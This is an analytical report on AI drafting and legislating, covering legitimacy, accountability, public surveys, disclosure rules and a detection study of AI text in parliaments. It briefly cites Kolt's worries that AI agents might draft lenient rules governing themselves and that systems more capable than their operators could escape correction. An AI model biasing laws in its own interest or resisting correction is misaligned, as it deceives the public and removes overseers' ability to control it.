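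How much people need to know a machine's real reasons depends on the decision. A taxpayer facing an audit needs to know what actually triggered it. But a bill is public, so people can judge the reasons given for it on their merits, regardless of what led to each clause. Human legislators also conceal their motives, and a selfish one may still offer a good argument. The real cause matters more when someone has planted a provision to benefit one company, because a respectable explanation can hide it.

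People also need a chance to change the law. If nobody could amend it, citizens would be in the same position as the warehouse workers, even if the law were explained to them very well.

The usual safeguard is to have a human review the machine's work. Danaher doubts that this is enough, because some systems may be too complex to review, and if only specialists can review them, power passes to the specialists. He also considers giving every citizen a personal AI assistant that explains the other systems, but objects that companies and governments hold the large datasets, that citizens would depend on whoever built the assistant, and that people might defer to it. He notes that in chess played by teams of humans and computers, strong players could do worse because they second-guessed the machine too often.

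The objection about data is weaker for legislation than for tax audits, since bills and statutes are usually public. For example, the Estonian who built a tool for finding errors in draft laws didn't need access to government files. Dependence on whoever builds the AI is still a problem, and so is deference to its advice, as the shared-adviser calculation shows.

More capable systems could create problems that explanations don't solve. Kolt describes laws that change faster than people can learn them, legal reasoning in forms people cannot read, and duties of care that no human could meet. Rules that adapted to each situation in real time would not be general or public, and Kolt thinks they would amount to arbitrary power instead of law. A legislature can prevent much of this by requiring every law to be published as a fixed text some time before it takes effect, although that would give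 up some of the speed that made the machine attractive.

### Someone to blame

Voters who hate a law can vote against the people who passed it, but they cannot vote out a language model, and no election result would embarrass or harm it. A model also does not live under the laws it makes, whereas a councillor who approves a careless heating law may meet the tenants whose homes are left cold, and may even be one of them.

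Accountability serves several purposes, and machines do badly on only some of them. Replacing a bad model could be quicker than replacing a legislator with four years left in office. But it is harder to see what would make a model careful in advance. Kolt reviews possible penalties for AI agents, including disabling them, banning them from some activities, confiscating their assets and destroying them. Developers may not want to build in such penalties, and people may be unable to impose them on a system more capable than themselves. It is also unclear whether the threat would deter an AI. Kolt suggests designing systems that treat the law as binding in itself, but says it is an open question whether researchers can do this.

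A more practical reply is that the system's operators can bear the consequences. Voters can remove the minister who adopted it, and a court can make its supplier pay damages. This works well if an identifiable person could have checked the decision and stopped it, but badly if responsibility is spread among many people. When a company trained the model, an official wrote the instructions, a committee approved the text and the full chamber voted on a thousand pages it had not read, each can blame another. The law could still name one person as responsible, but punishing someone who had no real chance of finding the mistake would not make the next law better.

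Legislatures without AI have the same weakness, since members often vote on bills that others wrote and few have read. But somebody on staff usually knows why a clause is there, and members or journalists can ask that person. Pickering and colleagues argue that parliaments need to preserve "a legible human chain of responsibility" to constituents. When an AI system makes the choices, that chain loses a person who could explain them, even if the elected members remain in office.

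### Equal citizens and the builders of the system

The people who train a model, write its instructions or decide when to update it have influence over any law it writes, beyond the one vote that each citizen has. That influence grows with every legislature that adopts the model. Danaher considers whether the real threat therefore comes from an elite of programmers rather than from the software. He finds this no more reassuring, because programmers would also be experts whom nobody chose to rule.

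The group that shapes an AI model's values can be very small. Kolt notes that the document setting out the values of Anthropic's model Claude lists five employees and several Claude models as its authors. The document guides a commercial product and has no legal force outside the company. But if lawmakers in many countries draft with Claude, the choices of those few authors could affect many laws. Kolt also sees a conflict of interest when AI agents help write the rules that apply to them. For example, an agent that trades online could draft lenient rules on cryptocurrency. At present, bias seems more likely to come from the interests of the company behind the agent than from any aim of the agent's own.

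Political influence has never been equal. Donors and newspaper owners have far more of it than most voters, and a chatbot may narrow the gap by giving a tenants' group some of the legal help that a landlords' association can buy. Danaher also discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automated decisions can protect minorities by leaving less room for officials' unconscious bias. Zarsky suspects that some of the unease about automation comes from majorities who benefit from that bias. Danaher doesn't endorse the argument, because programmers can build prejudice into software too, but he accepts that an automated procedure could be fairer if its makers took care.

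The model's builders can influence every party at once, whereas rival donors at least oppose each other. Few people could also detect that a model slightly favours one way of regulating rents, while anyone can see which party a newspaper supports. A legislature would reduce the problem by controlling its own model, publishing the instructions and letting every party test it. A personal model for each citizen would restore formal equality, but somebody would still have to build the models, which would represent some people more accurately than others.

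### Whether a court can find an intention

Judges often resolve an unclear law by asking what the legislature intended. A court might have to decide whether the 30 days in Porto Alegre's water-meter ordinance keep running during a strike at the water department. ChatGPT supplied the number, Rosário kept it, and the other councillors did not know where it came from, so it isn't obvious whose intention the judge should look for.

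As Rabanos and Spaić explain, the philosopher Joseph Raz held that a person makes law only by expressing an intention to make that law, and others have argued that a text without an author has no meaning. Rabanos and Spaić think language models have no intentions. Together, these views imply that a chatbot's text is not law and that no court can interpret it, but the ordinance took effect like any other.

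They distinguish between a lawmaker's intention to make a law of some sort, to produce this particular wording, and to change how people behave. Rosário intended to make a law and to stop the water department from charging people for stolen meters. But the wording lacked an intention behind it, because the model chose most of it. If the model had only supplied research for a human drafter, some of the wording would have been intended. If an AI system wrote laws without any request from a person, there would be no human intention behind them.

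A vote to adopt the text can supply much of what is missing. The legal theorist Francesca Poggi, whose work Rabanos and Spaić discuss, argues that members of a legislature share an intention to take part in a procedure and accept its result as law, but need not share an intention about what the text means. In Porto Alegre, one councillor might have assumed that a strike suspends the deadline and another that it doesn't, and most councillors probably never considered the question. The same is true when a human lawyer writes the bill. A vote therefore makes the wording law, and judges must work out its meaning from the words, context and purpose of the law, as they often do already.

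Rabanos and Spaić go further and argue that a text can become law with no intention behind its wording. In their thought experiment, a tribe finds a book of rules and agrees at a meeting to live by it. The chief uses it to settle disputes, and children learn from it. Then a member of the tribe discovers that a thousand cats produced the text by walking on typewriters, and a person picked out the passages that made sense. The member declares that the law is dead. Rabanos and Spaić think this is a mistake, because the book still does everything law does. They conclude that the output of a language model can count as law if people use it as law.

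The story seems right about the cats, but the meeting matters more than the conclusion suggests. The tribe read the book and decided to adopt it, so the process involved an intention, though not the author's. If the person in the woods had announced that the book was now in force, the tribe would have had good reason to ask who had put that person in charge. The conclusion also concerns only whether such a text can be law, which leaves open whether people should recognise it as law.

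AI creates a newer problem when it also writes the explanation of a bill. Courts may consult a bill's official justification to find its purpose, and ChatGPT wrote the justification for Rosário's bill as well as its articles. A judge who relied on such a document might find a purpose that no member had held or even read about. A short statement of purpose written by the sponsor would be more useful to the court than a long, polished one written by a model.

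### The bills that lobbyists already write

Anyone who thinks a law is illegitimate because a chatbot wrote it has to explain why a law written by a lobbyist or an aide is not. Cary Coglianese told NPR that many people feel "somewhat of an ick factor" about laws that humans didn't create, but he pointed out that humans have biases and limitations too.

The comparison shows that a law can be legitimate even if members did not write it themselves, but not that every way of obtaining a text is equally good. Many people object to laws written by lobbyists, so that practice is a poor standard for judging a new one. A lobbyist also has a known client, and a committee can question both of them. A member can ask an aide for reasons and dismiss the aide for bad work. A chatbot has no client in this sense, which may be an advantage, but its biases are harder to identify.

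The comparison with lobbyists also applies only to drafting. No legislature lets lobbyists vote, however many bills they write, so their role doesn't support giving an AI system a vote. Coglianese worries about a case in between, in which legislators keep the vote but stop thinking problems through and gradually leave decisions to their tools. He described the public reaction to South Korea's president quoting Gemini as "We elected a president, not an algorithm". In California, Maggy Krell has proposed an amendment to write that principle into a constitution.

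### What the public accepts

Public opinion can't settle a philosophical argument, but a legislature that loses people's consent will have trouble getting them to obey. Pickering and colleagues surveyed people in the UK and Japan in November 2024, and analysed the answers of 990 Britons and 2,117 Japanese. Respondents rated their support from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely") for two uses of AI in politics:

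| Use of AI | UK average | Japan average |
|---|---|---|
| Helping members of parliament make better decisions | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| AI or robots taking decisions for politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

The midpoint of the scale is 3, so neither public was keen even on assistance. Almost half of the Britons gave assistance the lowest rating, and nearly four in five gave that rating to letting AI decide. The gap between the two uses was much smaller in Japan.

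British graduates were more favourable than other Britons to AI that helps members, but less favourable to AI that decides, so knowing more about the world, or perhaps about politics, does not simply make people more willing to trust machines. In both countries, people who trusted government more were also more supportive of assistance. General opinions of AI mattered more. In the UK, each one-point rise in belief that AI is beneficial, on a seven-point scale, went with 0.23 points more support for assistance, or about 1.4 points from one end of the scale to the other.

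Right-leaning Britons were somewhat more supportive of both uses. The paper's discussion suggests that the left was more supportive in Japan, but the statistical results show no significant effect there. Brunel University of London's *As the UK government expands its use of AI, a new study* (2025) more accurately reports that ideology played little role in Japan. It also quotes Pickering's view of the findings: "AI may be fast, but democracy depends on consent".

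The survey did not say how good the AI would be. Some respondents may have pictured the unreliable chatbots of 2024, or actual robots, since the question mentioned them. Others may have objected to any machine in power, however capable. Researchers could separate these attitudes by telling some respondents that the system makes better decisions than members do and asking whether that changes their minds. If resistance stayed as high, it would concern a machine's right to make law rather than its competence.

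Other research reviewed by Pickering and colleagues suggests that both matter. In a 2023 British experiment on public services, people were more willing to accept AI that was accurate and transparent and let them appeal, and less willing when private companies were involved. A German study from the same year found more scepticism among people who value political participation, and more support among those who care mainly about results. These people seem to disagree about legitimacy much as the philosophers do.

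Estlund's objection would apply even if a large majority favoured an AI legislator. He asks whether a justification is acceptable to all reasonable points of view, and the minority could still have a reasonable complaint.

### Which objections better AI would remove

Objections about the quality of machine-made laws will weaken as the machines improve, and some may disappear. The shared-adviser problem reverses once the adviser is right more than 98% of the time, because 101 legislators who all follow it then do better than 101 who judge independently and are each right 60% of the time. The adviser's rare mistakes would still be dangerous, because all the legislators would make them together and none would have a reason to object.

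Progress in AI could either weaken or strengthen the objection about opacity. Better models should give clearer explanations, and researchers may learn to check whether those explanations are true. But the same models could also write laws too intricate for anyone to follow without help. The problem of legislative intent hardly depends on progress, because a vote to adopt a text establishes intent to the same extent whether the text is drafted well or badly.

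Estlund's objection won't weaken as AI improves, because he already grants that the expert is right. The objections from accountability and equality may become stronger. People tend to stop checking a system that is nearly always right, which gives more power to anyone who can alter it. Legislators would also lose the practice they need to notice a bad law or replace the system. If the system became more capable than its operators, they might not be able to correct it, as Kolt fears.

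The benefits of laws made by machines could still outweigh these lasting objections. If such laws prevented thousands of deaths a year, people who insisted on human lawmakers would have to say how many of those deaths they would accept to preserve self-government. A legislature could avoid most of this conflict by following the machine's advice but keeping the vote. It would have to choose between self-government and better laws only if its members kept rejecting good advice, and even then the voters could replace them.

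## Rules that keep legislators responsible

Even if only legislators can vote, they can leave most of a law to a chatbot as long as nobody asks who chose the words or whether anyone read them. Some parliaments want people to disclose their use of AI. A Californian proposal would go further and void any law in which AI had replaced human decisions. Both rules would be hard to enforce because outsiders can seldom tell how a text was written or how carefully a legislator read it.

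### What the guidelines ask for

The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an organization of 183 national parliaments, published guidelines on AI in December 2024. The short version for members, *Guidelines for AI in Parliaments*, lists human oversight as its first principle and says AI should "augment, not replace, human decision-making". The IPU's *Ethical principles* also recommends that parliaments label AI-assisted documents with the tool and its version.

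The AI model's version number would help a technician reproduce an error. But a legislator reading about a seven-day deadline in a colleague's heating bill would learn more from knowing whether it came from the sponsor or the model, and who checked it.

The IPU leaves most of the details to each parliament. Its *Risks and challenges for parliaments* advises them to write their own rules for disclosing AI use in lawmaking, to have experts validate what AI produces, and to be "extremely cautious" about putting AI into core legislative systems. By early 2026, more than 60 parliaments had taken significant action on AI, according to the IPU's *Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence* (2026). That count includes general laws on AI, special committees and inquiries, so it is a poor measure of how many parliaments have rules for their own members.

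Some legislatures have no rules on AI. Kansas News Service's *Some Kansas lawmakers use AI chatbots in the Statehouse* (2026) found no restrictions or guidelines on members' use of chatbots. The US House has a policy, which the Committee on House Administration described in its final report on AI in the Congress of 2023 and 2024. The policy sets out permitted and prohibited uses, and the House must review it at least once a year. As the committee describes it, the policy deals mainly with safe tools and data protection, and much less with who decides what a law says.

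### Staff and members in the European Parliament

Since 2024, European Parliament staff have had to label work they did with AI, such as briefings. Members do not have to, even when a chatbot writes an amendment that could become EU law.

The Parliament's administration can instruct its employees, but members answer to voters. To bind members, the Parliament may need to change its rules of procedure, which would mean members voting on a duty for themselves. Stanciuc reports that such a change would go through the constitutional affairs committee.

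In November 2026 the administration was preparing new guidelines based on three principles: be open about using AI, keep sensitive files out of public tools, and check all work before it goes out. Roberta Metsola, the Parliament's president, supports disclosure because voters must be able to hold lawmakers to account. That argument applies more to members than to staff, because voters cannot remove staff.

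A week later the Parliament adopted a resolution on AI by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. According to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026), the resolution opposes letting AI replace human political responsibility or lead to "purely automated" political decisions. Almost any use of AI would avoid being "purely automated", because even an amendment that a member hasn't read is still submitted by that member.

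### A New York bill on speeches

New York legislators have proposed a binding rule for speeches drafted with AI. Sam Pirozzolo introduced the bill in the Assembly on 2 September 2026, and Stephen Chan introduced a State Senate version a week later. According to the New York State Assembly's *A11684 Summary*, members would have to read out a standard disclosure before any remarks that AI had drafted "in whole or in part". Fanning (2026), who reported the bill in the newsletter piece *Did AI write that speech?*, says that "countless" New York lawmakers use AI to draft floor speeches.

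If that is right, members would soon hear the same sentence before most speeches and stop listening to it. The bill would also treat very different speeches alike. In January 2023, Jake Auchincloss read an AI-written speech in the US House after he and his staff had edited it several times. A rule covering any speech drafted partly by AI would give his speech the same label as one the speaker had never seen before delivering it. The bill's title also mentions only floor statements and debate, although the text of a law affects people far more than a speech about it.

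A more specific disclosure can be useful. In February 2026 Al Novstrup, a South Dakota representative, spoke for a bill to make the drugs ivermectin and hydroxychloroquine easier to obtain. He told the House that he was not qualified to judge the question, then read out parts of a summary by Google's Gemini, so his colleagues knew which claims came from the chatbot. He also warned that "you've always got to be skeptical".

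*Artificial intelligence crept into lawmaking in 2026, prompting excitement* (Hult, 2026) quotes Liz Larson, a state senator, who complains that people "aren't even ashamed" to say they just looked something up. She thinks they should have finished their research before a bill reaches a final vote. Members who say they looked something up may still not know whether it is true, and a disclosure rule could make this worse if they treated the label as a substitute for checking.

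### Who discloses in practice

Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, researchers in Sweden and Scotland, have tested whether people follow the existing guidelines. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026), they looked for AI writing in written statements to the UK Parliament and in motions (members' proposals) in the Swedish Parliament. Euronews' *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters* (2026) described the texts as speeches, but the researchers had deliberately avoided transcripts of speech.

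They first needed examples of each kind of writing. They took 1,400 texts from each country that predated chatbots, had a language model summarise each one, and then had a model write a full text from the summary in a new session. An aide with a few key points might use a chatbot in much the same way. They then trained a program to tell the human texts from the artificial ones by adding up a score:

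s = α + Σ wᵢ · fᵢ

Here f is how often a word or pair of words appears, w is its weight, and α is a constant. Weights are positive for words typical of AI and negative for words typical of people. If the total is zero or more, the program classifies the text as AI-written. For example, "UK" is more common in the human texts and "United Kingdom" in the AI ones. When the researchers replaced "United Kingdom" with "UK" in a sample paragraph, its score fell from 13.6 to 8.8. Anyone accused of using AI could see which words raised the text's score, which most detection software does not show.

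On paragraphs it had not seen in training, the program was right 95% of the time in English and 97% in Swedish. It wrongly flagged 6.2% of the human paragraphs in English and 4.3% in Swedish. Those rates are far too high for checking a long document paragraph by paragraph. If errors were independent, ten human-written English paragraphs would have a 1 − 0.938¹⁰ ≈ 47% chance of at least one false alarm. The researchers therefore classified each document as a whole and separately looked for single paragraphs, counting only those with scores well away from zero. They checked both methods on texts from just before ChatGPT's release, when almost any detection must have been a mistake.

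| Share of texts flagged | UK statements | Swedish motions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text, before chatbots | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Whole text, latest period | 2.1% | 6.5% |
| At least one paragraph, before chatbots | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| At least one paragraph, latest period | 15.5% | 9.4% |

The earlier figures are for 2021 in the UK and the 2021–22 session in Sweden. The latest figures are for 2026 in the UK and the 2025–26 session in Sweden, both up to April.

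The Swedish evidence is stronger than the UK evidence. The share of Swedish motions whose whole text was flagged rose every session, from 0.1% in 2022–23 to 1.9%, 4.7% and then 6.5%. At an average of about 2,700 motions a session, 6.5% is roughly 175 motions. The UK share was only 0.2% in 2025. It was 2.1% in 2026, but those data cover only four months, or about 260 statements at the usual rate, so 2.1% is about half a dozen texts.

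The UK paragraph figures also need some caution. The flagged share rose from 2.4% in 2021 to 3.5% in 2022, although ChatGPT was not available until the last month of 2022. Official prose may have been growing less like the older texts the program learned from. That could explain a point or two of the increase since then, but hardly a rise to 15.5%. The UK results are also weak evidence about ordinary members, because ministers make these statements and civil servants usually draft them.

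Suvanto and colleagues then searched all 17,774 recent texts for words such as "ChatGPT", "Claude" and "language model", and read the ones that contained them. None disclosed the use of AI. They call this an "egregious violation" of the guidelines, which seems too strong for advice that nobody has to follow. They also criticise the IPU for telling parliaments to make clear when AI output is "probabilistic rather than factual", because everything a language model writes is probabilistic, including the true sentences.

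### Why software cannot enforce disclosure

If a parliament ran this program on every motion to discipline members who had not disclosed using AI, the paragraph test would wrongly flag about 27 Swedish motions a session, at the error rates from before chatbots. The test on whole texts makes far fewer such mistakes, but it would miss a member who used AI for one important clause.

Members could also evade it. When the researchers replaced several words in a sample paragraph with synonyms, the score stayed above zero, as it did when they used an online tool that promises to make AI text sound human. But when they asked Gemini to make the paragraph more human-like, its versions scored slightly below zero. One paragraph is a small test, but it suggests that the software would catch only careless members. People do no better than software, and in most of the studies that Suvanto and colleagues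 cite, readers recognised AI text about as often as they would have by guessing.

Detection is therefore useful for measuring a trend across a whole chamber, but not for proving a case against one member. Disclosure has to depend on honesty, but at present members who disclose their use of AI risk having their bill rejected, and they risk almost nothing by staying silent. The councillor in Porto Alegre hid ChatGPT's role because he expected his colleagues to reject the bill if they knew.

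A chamber could change this by requiring members to state on every bill, yes or no, whether they used AI. A member who had used it would then have to lie in writing to hide it. A "yes" would also attract less attention once it appeared on many bills.

The question would have to be narrow. The Committee on House Administration found that AI was "already saturating" the US House because suppliers were adding it to the software that staff used every day, so people could be using it without having chosen to. The European Parliament has switched off some built-in AI features on its devices, but few legislatures will want to do without them altogether. A question about any use of AI would therefore get a "yes" for nearly every bill. It would be more useful to ask whether AI wrote any wording with legal effect, which leaves out spelling checks, searches and summaries.

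New York's legislature has considered a bill on court filings that offers a better model for disclosure. Under the bill, as described in the New York State Bar Association's *Is This AI Rule Necessary?*, a lawyer who drafted a document with generative AI would have to attach an affidavit disclosing the use of AI and certifying that a human had reviewed the source material and verified the content. Judges and legislatures both need the certification more than the disclosure.

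### The California amendment

Maggy Krell, a Democrat in the California Assembly, planned to introduce a constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026 that would prohibit AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking. A law would be invalid if AI was found to have replaced human decisions in making it. Krell told NPR that she wants to be clear about "what we will not cede to a machine".

The amendment needs two-thirds majorities in both houses (54 of the 80 Assembly members and 27 of the 40 senators) and then the approval of voters. Krell chose this route over an ordinary bill because it would put the question to the public. She would still allow AI in research, analysis and some drafting. The rule would apply only where AI had replaced human judgement, and Krell did not explain how anyone would establish that.

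Suppose a chatbot drafts the heating bill, and its sponsor reviews every clause with a lawyer, changes the deadline from five days to seven and keeps the rest. This law should stand, because people considered each choice. But the clauses the sponsor kept are word for word what the chatbot wrote, as they would be if the sponsor had never read them. A court couldn't tell from the text whether anyone had considered them, so it would have to find out what the sponsor did with the draft.

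Now suppose nobody reads the bill. The sponsor submits the chatbot's draft, the committee approves it without scrutiny, and members vote with their parties. The amendment is presumably meant for this case, but its effect is unclear even here. Every member made a decision of a kind by choosing to follow the party. If that is enough, the amendment would void almost no laws. If a court instead required members to have understood the text, it would have to decide how many members must understand it and how well. It might also have to decide whether one committee member who read the bill and asked a good question is enough to save the law.

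In a third case, a lobbyist for landlords writes the bill, and again nobody in the legislature reads it. The amendment would not apply, because a human wrote every word. If the lobbyist had used a chatbot without saying so, the law might be void for a reason that no legislator knew about. It is hard to see why elected members have done their job in one version and not in the other. Krell could fairly reply that one amendment does not have to fix every bad habit of legislatures, and that a lobbyist can at least explain what a clause is for. But if the aim is to keep decisions with the people voters chose, the rule should refer to decisions by members, not just by humans.

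Law professor Ryan Calo told NPR that a rule against AI has to specify precisely which uses it forbids and who must obey it. The three cases support his point. SB 574, a California bill on arbitration, was more precise. According to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Misusing AI Targeted by California Senate Bill* (2026), it would forbid arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI. An arbitration usually has one to three arbitrators, who hear one dispute and sign one award, so it is fairly clear whose decision the rule protects. This is less clear for a California law, which involves 120 legislators and a governor.

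If a court voided the heating law as a penalty, tenants would lose their right to a repair because a politician had been lazy. Any landlord facing repair costs under the law would have a reason to look for signs of AI, perhaps years after the vote, starting with the sponsor's own disclosure. An amendment that voids laws would therefore punish the openness that Metsola and the IPU want to encourage, and members would learn to delete their prompts.

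A narrower amendment could avoid most of this by allowing only elected members to vote on a bill and barring any AI system from enacting or changing a law without such a vote. Courts could easily apply it. It would have little immediate effect, because no legislature does what it would forbid, but it would fit Krell's remark that AI is "not the 4th branch of government". Preventing careless reading requires a different kind of rule that applies before the vote, while legislators can still fix the bill.

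### When a signature means little

Most of these rules require a human to sign, approve or take responsibility at the end. The evidence on how people handle AI output is mixed, and none of it comes from legislators reading bills. In the British test of software for sorting consultation replies, reviewers spent only seconds on each answer and left most of the software's choices unchanged. Dutch experiments found no sign that civil servants deferred more to an algorithm than to a human adviser. These results suggest that people may check AI output carelessly for the same reasons they check other people's work carelessly, such as having too much to check.

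Some researchers suspect that AI text is harder to check than human text. Suvanto and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Maynard, who argues that its fluent style may bypass the habits people use to judge whether a source is reliable. They also cite a study that recorded people's brain activity as they wrote essays and found weaker connectivity in those accustomed to working with a language model. The researchers who ran the study warn against reading too much into this, and writing an essay is very different from reviewing a bill. Paar's 2025 article on courts is more relevant. Paar argues that even limited support from AI can blur the line between a judge's decision and the machine's, until human oversight is only a formality.

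Legislators need time to check AI's work, and a rushed timetable takes that time away while giving them more reason to use AI. In February 2026, the Kansas House voted on 113 bills in two days. If it sat for ten hours each day, members had less than 11 minutes per bill, including debate and voting. Stephanie Sawyer Clayton, a Democratic representative, told Kansas News Service that colleagues were turning to chatbots "because they have no other choice".

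Skill matters as much. John McCullough heads South Dakota's Legislative Research Council, which publishes the state's laws. He asked an AI tool about an obscure legislative question and got an answer that cited a South Dakota law. He knew no such law existed and typed a reply saying so. The tool returned an apology and attributed the law to North Dakota, where it did not exist either. A member without legal training might well have accepted the first answer, and a fairly careful one might have stopped checking after the correction.

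Kent Roe, a South Dakota representative who runs all his bill drafts through the chatbot Grok, has a test that needs no legal training. He asks the same question ten times and trusts the answer if nine replies are similar. This catches guesses that vary from one run to the next, but it would not catch an error from an outdated copy of a statute, because the chatbot could repeat it all ten times.

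The reviewer also needs the authority to reject a text, because otherwise the review is only advice. An aide who finds a mistake an hour before the deadline can tell the member, but usually cannot stop the bill. The IPU's guidance on oversight recommends that a parliament name a position or body with the authority to withdraw an AI system that fails to meet its standards, and the same should apply to texts.

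The IPU distinguishes three forms of oversight. A human can approve each decision ("in the loop"), monitor a system that runs by itself ("on the loop"), or watch its wider effects on society ("in command"). The IPU warns that approving every decision is not always feasible when a system works very fast or handles large volumes. A legislature has less excuse than most users of AI for skipping that approval, because it sets its own pace, as Kansas did when it took up 113 bills in two days.

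### Sponsors, lawyers, tools and staff

Most bills already carry a sponsor's name, so making one member responsible for each text would change little by itself. Porto Alegre's water-meter ordinance, for example, had a known sponsor. Naming a member helps only if that member has to answer for the details, for instance by explaining to a committee why the deadline is seven days and what happens if a part takes three weeks to arrive. A sponsor who has read the bill can do this without preparation. The prospect of public embarrassment is probably a better incentive to read it than the remote chance that a court will void the law.

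This would work less well for a bill of a thousand pages, which no single member could explain, and for amendments that party leaders add at the last minute. A chamber could divide a long bill and name a member to explain each part. It could also refuse any amendment that no member will explain.

Review by the legislature's own lawyers has been in use longer. In South Dakota, legal experts at the Legislative Research Council must review each proposal before it joins the session's list of bills. Legislators there told Hult they were largely confident that this review and the many votes on each bill would catch AI's errors. R. Shawn Tornow, a former representative, was less sure, and noted that some bills were badly written before AI existed.

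A compulsory review should catch most invented citations and many conflicts with existing law. It is less likely to stop a bad policy written in correct legal form, such as making taxpayers pay for worn-out boilers, because the lawyers work for members and do not set policy. The review also needs enough lawyers. McCullough says South Dakota has the smallest state legislative staff in the country, so a surge of long AI drafts could leave them time for only a quick look at each bill. In the US House, where the lawyers are already overloaded, a member can skip the review.

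Tools run by the parliament itself would mainly help with secrecy and record-keeping. The European Parliament is building one for sensitive work. Such a tool could save each prompt and answer next to the draft, so that a committee could see which clauses the member had asked for and which the model had added. A parliament can also learn from early trials how its staff use AI. In June 2023 the US House gave 200 staff licences for one tool in return for information on how they used it. It collected more than 200 examples, which informed its policy.

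The records would need protection, because the administration would hold every party's unfinished drafts, including the opposition's. Members should probably control their own records until they submit the bill. Even with this protection, nobody could make them use the official tool. The European Parliament will continue to allow ChatGPT, Claude and Llama for less sensitive tasks, and a member who wanted to leave no record could use a private phone.

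More staff would address the cause more directly than any of these rules. Sawyer Clayton points out that legislative staff exist to write summaries and find data, the tasks that members now give to chatbots. In its April 2026 motion, the IPU committee also called for members and staff to have access to independent expertise and continuous training. AI is also more useful to skilled people. Amber Hulse, a lawyer in the South Dakota Senate, had two days to find out how other states treat people who fail to report a suicide threat. She used AI summaries to work out where to look, and she knew what a good answer required because she had done this kind of research by hand in law school.

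New staff will use chatbots too, and a member can sign an aide's draft without reading it, just as they can a chatbot's. Hiring also costs money every year, while a slower timetable costs very little. Since 2016, California's constitution has required a bill to be public in its final form for 72 hours before the vote, unless the governor declares an emergency. The rule is not specific to AI, but it gives members, journalists and opponents time to find a planted exemption or a wrong cross-reference, whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

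### A procedure for a chamber

The parts of these proposals that work before the vote fit together quite well. A chamber could adopt them through its own rules, without amending a constitution:

| Step | Experience so far |
|---|---|
| 1. Every bill and amendment carries an answer, yes or no, to whether AI wrote any wording with legal effect. If yes, the sponsor lists the clauses. | European Parliament staff have labelled AI work since 2024. Untried for members' bills, as far as is known. |
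| 2. The sponsor certifies having read the whole text and checked what AI supplied, and answers a committee's questions on any clause. | New York has considered a similar certificate for court filings. Untried for bills. |
| 3. Non-partisan lawyers review the bill before it joins the list, and can hold it until the sponsor corrects its legal references. | South Dakota requires a review. A power to hold bills over AI errors seems to be untried. |
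| 4. The final text is public for at least 72 hours before the vote. | In force in California since 2016. |
| 5. The chamber offers its own AI tool, which saves the prompts with the draft. The sponsor releases them on submitting the bill. | The European Parliament is building a tool. Releasing the prompts is untried. |
| 6. Once a year, researchers plant errors in draft bills and publish how many the reviewers found. | Untried. |
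| 7. A missing or false answer sends the bill back to committee. If the law has already passed, it stands, and the member faces the chamber's disciplinary rules. | Untried. |

Several details would need testing. A sponsor might tick "yes" and list every clause to be safe, and colleagues would learn nothing from the list. The committee could discourage this by asking about the listed clauses first, so that listing more clauses would lengthen the hearing. Ten minutes of questions on each of the 113 Kansas bills would have taken almost 19 hours, so to take the second step seriously, a chamber would have to pass fewer bills or begin its hearings much earlier.

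The waiting period will probably meet the most resistance, because a majority that wants to act quickly gains from surprise. The first two steps need no new staff, and a chamber could try them for one session. It should run the test with planted errors in the same session, since a certificate offers little assurance if the people who sign it miss most of the mistakes.
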